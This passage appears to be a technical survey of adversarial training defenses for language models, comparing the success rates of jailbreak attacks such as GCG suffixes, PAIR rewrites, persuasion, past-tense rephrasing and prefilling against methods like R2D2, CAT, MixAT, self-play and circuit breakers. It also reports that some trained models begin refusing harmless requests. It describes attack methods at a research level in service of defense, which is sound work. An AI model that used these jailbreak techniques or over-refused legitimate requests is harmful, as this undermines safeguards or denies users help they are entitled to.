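With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate against R2D2 rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% for past-tense ones. The past-tense rates were lower with two other judges, 56% and 79%, but still much higher than for direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test Zephyr, so the effect of R2D2's training is uncertain. But by GPT-4's count, even if the past-tense attack had worked on every request to Zephyr, the training could have lowered its success rate by only 2 percentage points.

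They also tried the future tense, which worked less well than the past tense on the seven other models in the main comparison. On R2D2, the two were about equally effective. With GPT-4 as the judge, the future tense succeeded 94% of the time and the past tense 98%, while the other two judges scored the future tense higher. R2D2's weakness therefore seems to involve new wording in general more than the past tense specifically.

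Xhonneux and colleagues observed a similar dependence on wording. R2D2 refused both harmful and harmless commands but answered some of them when they were rephrased as polite questions. The effect on harmful requests was modest, however. Polite versions of HarmBench requests succeeded 12.5% of the time on R2D2, compared with 52.5% on Zephyr, although the automated judge missed some harmful answers. So R2D2's protection extended to one simple change of phrasing.

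Fine-tuning on suitable examples easily closes the past-tense gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on refusals of 394 past-tense questions based on half of the requests, then tested it on the other half. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to 0% when they made up 5%. At 5%, however, the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. The model could evidently learn to refuse past-tense questions, but its original safety training hadn't taught it to.

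### Suffix training on other models

R2D2 is a single 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might generalize better from the same training. But Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. None of those families had undergone R2D2 training, so the finding doesn't show how the effect of adversarial training changes with model size.

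In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes. They varied the length of the training suffixes from 5 to 50 tokens and tested the models on suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Long suffixes are stronger attacks but take more compute to produce, so they wanted to know how long the training suffixes need to be.

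Their theory uses a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. It receives solved examples of a regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. An attacker can add $M_{\text{test}}$ altered examples at the end of the list, while training uses $M_{\text{train}}$. For a list of $N$ original examples, the bound on the model's error contains a term of order

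$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same. In experiments on real models, training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success of attacks with suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every setting. GCG's success also correlated with the predicted ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. The relation was less consistent for other suffix attacks.

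One of those attacks, the gradient-based AutoDAN, produces readable suffixes, yet training on GCG reduced its success to nearly zero in most cases. The training apparently taught these models something about suffixes that doesn't depend on whether they are readable, since a model that had learned only to refuse gibberish should not have resisted AutoDAN so well.

Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks without suffixes. DeepInception places a request inside nested stories, and PAIR rewrites the request. The table gives both attacks' success rates for different training lengths.

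| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 20-token suffixes, the training stopped DeepInception completely and reduced PAIR's success by 50% on Vicuna and 65% on Qwen. R2D2 reduced PAIR's success considerably less. This may be because Vicuna and Qwen already had some tendency to refuse, which the training could strengthen, whereas R2D2 started from a base model. The two studies also used different test requests and training methods, so the cause remains uncertain.

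Training on longer suffixes didn't help against PAIR. Suffixes of 50 tokens gave slightly worse protection than suffixes of 20, although protection against suffix attacks generally kept improving with length. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that suffix attacks work differently from other attacks. Some of the benefit against PAIR probably comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which happens even with the shortest suffixes.

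### Perturbing token vectors

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided searching for text altogether. A model converts each token $v_i$ into a vector $E(v_i)$, called an *embedding*, before processing it. Their method adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding in a harmful request:

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \ldots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

The bound $\epsilon$ is the maximum distance each embedding can move from its original position. Xhonneux and colleagues set it between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of the model's embeddings. The altered embeddings normally don't correspond to any text, so a user couldn't type them as a prompt.

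Embedding perturbations take much less compute to find than suffixes, because embeddings can change gradually in the direction the gradient indicates. GCG has to jump from one token to another and run the model on every candidate swap. For one example, five GCG steps in R2D2 take 2,570 passes through the model, counting forward passes to compute the loss and backward passes to compute gradients, while ten steps on embeddings take 20.

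The computation saved over a full training run is harder to estimate. Xhonneux and colleagues report 299 times less computation than R2D2, assuming that R2D2 makes 2,000 training updates with 32 attacks each. With the 500 updates and 8 attacks that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the same formula gives R2D2 about 10 million passes instead of 166 million. The two new methods, CAT and CAPO, needed about 230,000 and 550,000 passes, which would be roughly 44 and 19 times fewer than R2D2 with those settings.

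CAT (continuous adversarial training) uses toward and away losses much like R2D2's, plus fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization) does not need those conversations. It compares the trained model with a copy of the original and trains toward a fixed gap between the preference for refusing and the preference for complying. Because the gap has a target size, training does not reward moving ever further from the original behavior.

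The table shows success rates on 40 requests before and after training, with the relative reduction in parentheses. It omits Llama 2, on which PAIR never succeeded. R2D2 is included for comparison, and its "before" figures are Zephyr's because R2D2 started from a base model.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% (80%) | 12.5% → 2.5% (80%) | 40% → 40% (0%) |
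| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% (100%) | 12.5% → 0% (100%) | 40% → 0% (100%) |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% (93%) | 12.5% → 5% (60%) | 27.5% → 15% (45%) |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% (75%) | 12.5% → 5% (60%) | 27.5% → 12.5% (55%) |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% (80%) | 65% → 0% (100%) | 90% → 77.5% (14%) |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% (93%) | 60% → 0% (100%) | 87.5% → 10% (89%) |
| R2D2 | 75% → 0% (100%) | 60% → 0% (100%) | 87.5% → 60% (31%) |

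The paper's results table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but the main text and the list of training settings call it CAT. The text also gives PAIR's success rate on R2D2 as 40%, while the table gives 60%.

Training on embedding perturbations reduced GCG's success by at least 75% on every model, but the reduction for PAIR ranged from 0% to 100%. CAT did almost nothing against PAIR on Mistral and stopped most of it on Zephyr, although both models come from the same base. This may be because the Zephyr model became more cautious in general, since it refused 217 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions while the Mistral model refused 20. The choice of loss also mattered, since CAT did not reduce PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini and CAPO reduced it to zero.

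Xhonneux and colleagues checked that the perturbations were responsible for the protection against GCG. Without them, the same fine-tuning changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. They did not check this for PAIR, so training the model to refuse could explain some of the gains against that attack.

### Perturbing hidden states

The same approach works deeper inside a model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part $f_{\theta_1}$ and a late part $g_{\theta_2}$ and perturbed the activations that pass between them:

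$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so perturbing them might trigger a failure that some unknown prompt could also cause, without anyone having to find that prompt. Training on these perturbations could help against fluent attacks as well as gibberish ones, because the method doesn't depend on what the attack looks like. But some perturbed states may be impossible to reach with any real input, in which case the model trains on problems that never occur.

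Casper and colleagues tested the method on *trojans*, hidden triggers they had planted in models, and on types of attack left out of training. It usually did better than perturbing the input. They didn't test GCG or PAIR. In their experiments with image classifiers, most of the models trained on small pixel changes became more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

Their method looks for any perturbation that worsens the model's normal answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead searched for perturbations that produce a specific harmful answer. They perturbed only the prompt tokens, at four layers at once, with a separate bound for each layer. For the jailbreak tests, they combined this with embedding perturbations, and the combined method used about 36 times fewer processor-hours than R2D2.

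The results for Llama 3 8B include a useful control, a model that received the same refusal training without perturbations:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training only | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Compared with the original model, the full method reduced GCG by 95% and PAIR by 63%. Refusal training alone, the control, cut GCG by 80% but failed to reduce PAIR and may have made it worse. Adding the perturbations then cut GCG and PAIR by a further 77% each, and prefilling by about 50%. In this experiment, the perturbations were therefore as effective against PAIR as against GCG. The model still complied with nearly all harmless requests, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

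These success rates are low and somewhat unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge marked as harmful were harmless. They also jailbroke the trained Llama 3 model by hand with ordinary language, though they found this relatively difficult. They didn't test AutoDAN or persuasion techniques.

ReFAT, another form of latent adversarial training, gave similarly even protection across attacks. The evidence that protection carries over to fluent attacks is therefore stronger for latent adversarial training than for R2D2 or CAT, although PAIR is the only fluent attack in these tests that rewrites requests.

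### Why a small ball may miss a rewrite

Embedding perturbations slightly move the vectors of tokens already in a request, while a GCG suffix adds new tokens, so the perturbations used in training don't include such suffixes. They are also too small to turn one token into another. If two token vectors have the same length and unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, which is 28 times a perturbation radius of 0.05 times the length. Training on such small changes must therefore protect against suffixes indirectly, by changing how the model processes the request.

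GCG suffixes seem to work by weakening refusal at the last few tokens before the answer. Perturbing the request's embeddings could have the same effect while leaving the request recognizable. A model that learns to refuse despite these perturbations would also gain protection against other attacks that weaken refusal in a similar way. This fits the good results against AutoDAN, which also leaves the request intact.

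A persuasive rewrite can drop the words that signal harm, which puts it far from every prompt in the model's training data. Making refusal more stable around the original prompts doesn't teach the model to recognize such a rewrite. Some of PAIR's rewrites still state the request fairly plainly, which could explain why protection only sometimes carries over to PAIR.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyze suffix attacks mathematically by adding an embedding layer to the regression model described above. During training, an attacker can move the embedding of each solved example within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead alters the last few examples in the input. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error that falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so training on larger embedding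 changes can protect against changes to the input itself.

However, the theorem doesn't cover persuasion, because a persuasive rewrite changes the question that the model has to answer. In the theorem, that question stays the same, as a harmful request does when an attacker adds a suffix. Fu and Wang observe that embedding training has protected against both kinds of attack in practice, but the PAIR results on Mistral and Phi-3-mini show that it doesn't always.

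Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the problem as a difference between two averages. Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ be the worst loss within the allowed changes around a prompt $x$. Training minimizes its average over a limited dataset $\mathcal{D}$, but safety in use depends on its average over the whole distribution $q$ of prompts and answers:

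$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

A better search for perturbations lowers the first average but may barely lower the second if the dataset contains too few kinds of prompt. Such a dataset can easily miss natural inputs like past-tense questions and translations. Hu and colleagues distinguish these inputs from GCG suffixes, which usually exploit one particular model. Natural prompts that work on one model tend to work on others.

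Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, starts with harmful answers and generates prompts that could have led to them. It uses a *diffusion model*, a language model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so can work backward from answer to prompt. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. They then trained on embedding perturbations around these 1,600 prompts rather than around the original requests.

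They also prove that if the generated and real distributions of prompts differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in total variation distance, and the loss never exceeds $M$, the average loss over generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$. Nobody knows the real distribution of harmful prompts, so $\varepsilon$ can't be measured directly. In tests, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B were substantially more robust when trained with this method than with earlier forms of adversarial training. The method still perturbs embeddings, but around a much wider range of prompts and without a fixed radius, so only the number of search steps limits the perturbations.

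## Training on persuasive prompts and on both kinds

Persuasive rewrites often get past models trained on optimized suffixes or embedding perturbations. Researchers can also test the reverse by defending a model against persuasion and then attacking it with gibberish.

### Defenses against persuasion, tested on GCG

After building PAP, Zeng and colleagues first tested it against two defenses that other researchers had proposed for gibberish prompts. In one, a second model paraphrases each prompt before the target model receives it. In the other, *retokenization*, the system splits words into smaller fragments than usual. Paraphrasing lowered PAP's success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 7B but only to 60% on GPT-4. Retokenization lowered it to 24% on Llama 2 and 76% on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the persuasion still works on GPT-4 because the stronger model is better at interpreting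 altered text.

They then designed defenses against persuasion itself. One is a *system prompt*, a standing instruction from the developer, that describes the model as hard to persuade and able to tell right from wrong. Another is a summarizer, which uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 to reduce each prompt to its core request. Its training data paired persuasive prompts with the plain requests behind them and included harmless examples. The table shows attack success rates on 50 requests before and after each defense.

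| Defense | Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | PAP | 92% → 30% | 94% → 12% | 92% → 38% |
| System prompt | PAIR | 30% → 14% | 42% → 0% | 54% → 14% |
| System prompt | GCG | 16% → 4% | 86% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Summarizer | PAP | 92% → 2% | 94% → 4% | 92% → 2% |
| Summarizer | PAIR | 30% → 0% | 42% → 6% | 54% → 6% |
| Summarizer | GCG | 16% → 2% | 86% → 8% | 0% → 0% |

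On GPT-3.5, an instruction to resist persuasion stopped GCG completely but let some persuasive prompts through. Zeng and colleagues take this as a hint that gibberish suffixes may be a kind of persuasion that only a language model can read.

The evidence for this is limited because it comes mainly from one 2023 model, GPT-3.5. GCG never worked on GPT-4 in this test and seldom worked on Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5 with fixed suffixes, reused from open models such as Llama 2, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3.5's weights. Those suffixes were optimized without the new system prompt, and almost any added text might have disrupted them. A neutral system prompt of the same length would have been a useful control. An attacker who knew about the defense could also have searched for new suffixes on an open model with the system prompt in place.

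The summarizer's success against GCG is simpler to explain, because a summary can drop the suffix and pass on the intact request, which the model already refuses. But the summarizer lowered GPT-4's score on a test of conversational ability from 8.97 to 6.65, while the system prompt lowered it only to 8.85.

### Training on persuasion alone

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, provide a better test because they changed the models themselves and then ran GCG directly against the changed models. As a baseline for their own method, they trained six models to refuse PAP rewrites, using persuasion techniques picked at random from all 40. The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests before and after this training, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. All six models date from 2023 or 2024.

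| Model | Direct request | PAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85% → 17.5% | 87.5% → 2.5% | 97.5% → 15% | 85% → 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% → 12.5% | 77.5% → 10% | 95% → 65% | 80% → 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% → 22.5% | 45% → 2.5% | 67.5% → 22.5% | 47.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% → 15% | 67.5% → 5% | 77.5% → 22.5% | 57.5% → 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15% → 5% | 57.5% → 10% | 82.5% → 50% | 70% → 67.5% |
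| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10% → 17.5% | 60% → 35% | 97.5% → 92.5% | 70% → 80% |

GCG's success rate fell by more than a third on Zephyr and Mistral and hardly at all on the other models. Zephyr and Mistral were also the only two that answered most plainly worded harmful requests before training, and the success rate of those requests fell by 67.5 points on each. Almost any refusal training would have helped these two models, so their protection against GCG probably came from learning to refuse harmful requests in general. On models that already refused most plain requests, training on persuasive prompts added no measurable protection against gibberish. This fits the hijacking account of GCG suffixes.

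After Qwen 2.5 32B was trained on PAP, PAP itself still succeeded 35% of the time and PAIR 92.5%, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. The training seems largely to have failed on this model, so its GCG result is weak evidence about whether protection against persuasive prompts carries over to gibberish ones.

On Llama 3 8B, training on embedding perturbations with Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but did not reduce PAIR's, which went from 67.5% to 70%. PAP training on the same model cut PAIR's success rate by two-thirds but slightly raised GCG's.

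### Perturbing persuasive rewrites

MixAT, short for mixed adversarial training, applies embedding perturbations to persuasive rewrites. Let $\mathcal{R}(x)$ be the set of persuasive rewrites of a harmful request $x$. MixAT trains on attacks from the set

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $x'$ is one rewrite and $\delta$ is a small change to its token embeddings. The search for $\delta$ and the weight updates work as in CAT. A mixing ratio $\alpha$ sets the probability that a batch uses rewrites. The default is 0.5, and the remaining batches use perturbations of the plain request.

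MixAT thus keeps the ball of allowed perturbations small but moves its center from the original request to the rewrite.

The next table compares the results on Zephyr 7B. The worst-case rate also covers AutoDAN and direct requests.

| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Handwritten jailbreaks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
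| CAT (embedding perturbations) | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| PAP only | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG samples | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2 and PAP training have the same worst-case rate: each model gives a harmful answer to 77.5% of the requests under at least one attack. R2D2 resists GCG better and PAP training resists persuasion better, so a developer who tested only one of these attacks would choose the model that resists it and miss that model's weakness to the other.

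PAIR's 7.5% success rate against R2D2 is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Mazeika and colleagues, who measured 48%, and Xhonneux and colleagues, who measured 60%. Dékány and colleagues also ran PAIR on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, another safety benchmark, where it succeeded 87.5% of the time against R2D2 and 90% against undefended Zephyr. The 7.5% therefore seems to depend on the requests or the attack settings, and it is weak evidence that suffix training protects against rewrites. The PAP result is more consistent with earlier work, since R2D2 reduced PAP's success rate by 26%, the same relative reduction as in HarmBench.

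MixAT did much better against the full set of attacks. Its worst-case rate on Zephyr was 15% in the results table and 12.5% in the paper's text, a difference of one request. The rate was 7.5% on Qwen 2.5 32B, 12.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 15% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 25% on Llama 3 8B. It was much higher on Mistral 7B, at 52.5%, where GCG succeeded on 40% of requests and PAIR on 25%. The abstract's claim of a worst-case rate below 20% holds for four of the six models.

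GCG was the main remaining weakness on most of these models, but GCG suffixes found on other models all failed against the MixAT versions of Zephyr and Llama 3. GCG found working suffixes only by searching on the trained model itself, and that search would be harder for an attacker without access to the model's weights.

Adding GCG suffixes to the training data mostly closed this gap. Dékány and colleagues made GCG prompts 10% of the training examples and again added embedding perturbations. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B. But searching for the suffixes raised Zephyr's training time on one H200 processor from about two hours to sixteen. Dékány and colleagues considered that too much computation for a modest gain in overall robustness.

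### Combining or alternating

A simpler way to train on both kinds of attack is to alternate between them. DualAT, a variant that Dékány and colleagues built for comparison, uses either a persuasive rewrite without any perturbation or a perturbed plain request. Its set of attacks is a union:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{DualAT}}(x) = \mathcal{R}(x)\,\cup\,\{\,x + \delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

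This set contains no perturbed rewrites. The table shows how the two methods performed on Zephyr as the share of persuasive rewrites in training increased.

| Share of rewrites | DualAT, GCG | DualAT, worst case | MixAT, GCG | MixAT, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 15% | 47.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 30% | 32.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
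| 100% | 55% | 77.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Both methods in the bottom row train only on persuasive rewrites, but MixAT also perturbs the rewrites' embeddings. The perturbation reduced GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, although neither model saw any gibberish in training. So MixAT's protection against suffixes comes from the perturbations, and persuasive rewrites can serve as the starting text without weakening it.

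When training alternates between rewrites and perturbations, each batch of rewrites replaces a batch of perturbations, so protection against GCG weakens as the share of rewrites grows. MixAT avoids this trade-off because all its examples contain a perturbation, whatever the ratio.

At a ratio of one half, combining also helped against fluent attacks. PAIR's success rate was 15% with DualAT and 0% with MixAT, and TAP's was 10% and 0%. One likely reason is that each perturbed rewrite represents many similar prompts, including some that PAIR or TAP might find. Dékány and colleagues compared text embeddings for a few example prompts and found that perturbed rewrites were farther from the original request than either kind of attack alone. This comparison illustrates the explanation but has too few examples to test it well.

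These figures come from single training runs with 40 requests. DualAT matched MixAT's default result of 15% when rewrites made up 70% of its training. Part of the benefit of combining is that the share of rewrites matters less. When that share was at least 30%, MixAT's worst-case rate stayed between 5% and 20%, while DualAT's ranged from 15% to 77.5%.

MixAT also needed new attacks as the model changed during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, MixAT's worst-case rate rose to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

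### More varied fluent prompts

Users have invented many tactics that PAP's catalog doesn't cover. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) extracted about 5,700 distinct tactics from about 17,000 harmful prompts in public chatbot logs, such as adding a disclaimer or hiding harm in humor. They had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven of these tactics at a time. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with model answers. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, and harmless prompts that resemble each type.

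They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on general instructions with and without the WildJailbreak data. Adding the data reduced the success rate of held-out jailbreaks of the same kind from 71% to 1.7%. It also reduced the success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which people had written and which came from another source, from 66% to 14%, so much of the protection extended to other fluent attacks.

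The model had to be trained on both plain and disguised harmful requests. When trained only on plain ones, it still answered 57.5% of the held-out jailbreaks. When trained only on disguised ones, it answered 20.8% of HarmBench's plain requests, compared with 3.1% after training on both. Without harmless examples in training, it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% after training on the full mixture. Jiang and colleagues' main results don't include GCG attacks on the trained models, so they show only that protection carries over among fluent attacks.

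Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method from Samvelyan and colleagues, also produces varied attack prompts for training. Dékány and colleagues class it as static because it generates the prompts before training starts. MixAT worked less well with attacks prepared in advance, which suggests that variety may not make up for using prompts the model has already learned to resist.

Hu and colleagues' study of distributional adversarial training, which perturbs prompts written by a diffusion model, is a more useful source of results on both kinds of attack. They tested several versions of Llama 3 8B, including one trained with MixAT and GCG samples, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

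| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-written prompts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG samples | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Varied prompts only | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% |
| Varied prompts with perturbations | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Training on varied prompts alone cut GCG's success rate by about half, from 39% to 20%. PAP training on the same model did not reduce it, although the two experiments used different requests and judges. Wider coverage of ordinary language may therefore provide some protection against gibberish. Adding perturbations reduced GCG's success rate further, to 8%. It also stopped an attack that tries many random alterations of a prompt. That attack had succeeded on 88% of requests against the model trained on varied prompts alone, which accounts for that model's high worst-case rate.

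MixAT looks much worse here than in its own evaluation because Hu and colleagues added an attack that it had not faced. Their own model had an advantage on that attack, since the same method wrote its training prompts and the test prompts, though for different requests. MixAT with GCG samples did slightly better than their model on GCG and PAIR. The 77% still shows that MixAT's protection against persuasion, role-play and suffixes did not extend to every fluent prompt.

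The quality of the varied prompts also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behavior, diffusion-written attacks failed on 78% of requests, compared with 39% when they trained on the 16 least effective. Both models answered harmless requests at similar rates. With a single effective prompt per behavior, the attacks failed on 46% of requests.

### Training attacker and defender together

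Developers can train a second model to keep finding new prompts instead of collecting varied ones themselves. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called AdvGame. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, a defender model answers, and a judge model compares pairs of results. The defender is trained to deflect harmful requests and help with harmless ones, while the attacker is trained to make the defender confuse the two.

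Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker only when the defender gives the wrong type of answer. The two goals are therefore not exact opposites, because an attacker rewarded for any bad answer could succeed by making the defender produce nonsense. Rewrites that change the meaning of the request always rank below faithful ones, and a penalty keeps the attacker's writing close to ordinary language. Because the training leaves gibberish to perplexity filters, GCG is a good test of whether the defense carries over to gibberish prompts.

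They compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam. The table gives success rates for attacks run directly on each finished model, with relative reductions in parentheses. Both original models date from 2024.

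| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% (17%) | 40.3% (17%) | 23.4% (62%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvGame | 7.2% (84%) | 10.0% (80%) | 25.3% (59%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% (44%) | 34.5% (30%) | 25.3% (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% (79%) | 12.8% (74%) | 24.4% (43%) |

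AdvGame's protection against fluent attacks partly carried over to GCG. The Qwen results are better evidence than the Llama results because AdvGame made Llama much more cautious. Llama answered 98.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts before AdvGame training and 69.9% after, while Qwen's share fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Training on readable attacks cut GCG's success on Qwen by more than half without a large rise in refusals. PAP training carried over far less than this on every model that already refused most plain requests.

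Self-RedTeam trained Qwen on fluent attacks, yet this reduced GCG's success much more than PAIR's. GCG tries to make the model's answer begin with a particular opening, so a model that has merely learned to begin its answers differently might be harder for GCG to attack. If so, some of the apparent carry-over would disappear against a version of GCG that aimed for a more suitable opening. Neither paper's main results include such a test.

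Training against an attacker that keeps learning seems to protect a model better. When Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen against an attacker that had learned only the required format, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker also learned to jailbreak. For "Do Anything Now" prompts, the rates were 15.0% and 10.3%. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also found that self-play protected models better than training against a static attacker.

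But an attacker that learns can settle on a few tricks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same request. In simplified form, an attempt with reward $r$ receives the score

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose one of four attempts earns 0.9 and the others 0.1. The successful attempt scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes its framing more likely and the alternatives less so. Over many updates, one framing can crowd out the rest.

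Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this collapse in their attackers. Their best Qwen 2.5 7B defender, trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, still improved a great deal on some tests, such as WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate fell from 85.9% to 21.2%. The success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may be the reason. They report no separate result for GCG.

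Two existing methods for keeping the attacker's word choice varied did not solve the problem. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune, while the other left the dominant strategy in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding the attacker for strategies it has not used before, or also training the defender on jailbreaks in other styles from outside sources.

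## Circuit breakers and other changes to internal representations

Adversarial training works best against attacks that resemble the ones used in training, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how varied those attacks are. Circuit breakers instead interrupt the model as it produces a harmful answer. Gibberish and fluent attacks lead to much the same harmful answers, so this defense might work without any information about the prompt.

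In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that the internal states behind a harmful output don't depend on the attack that elicited it, and they build a defense on this idea. If they are right, a developer has to cover the range of harmful outputs but not the range of prompts that could elicit them.

### How Representation Rerouting works

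The circuit breaker method, Representation Rerouting (RR), fine-tunes a chat model on two sets of text. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The *retain set* contains text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound risky and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

A harmful request tends to put a model that already refuses well into a refusing state, even if the training text continues with a harmful answer. The method is meant to act only once refusal has failed, so Zou and colleagues included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that led to them.

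Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has small trainable additions to its weights. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of the frozen copy on text $x$, and $h'(x)$ those of the trained copy. Each training step $t$, out of $T$ in total, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set and a batch $x_r$ from the retain set.
2. Run both copies on both batches and record the activations at the chosen layers (10 and 20 in the main experiments).
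3. Compute a rerouting loss on the harmful text and a retain loss on the rest:

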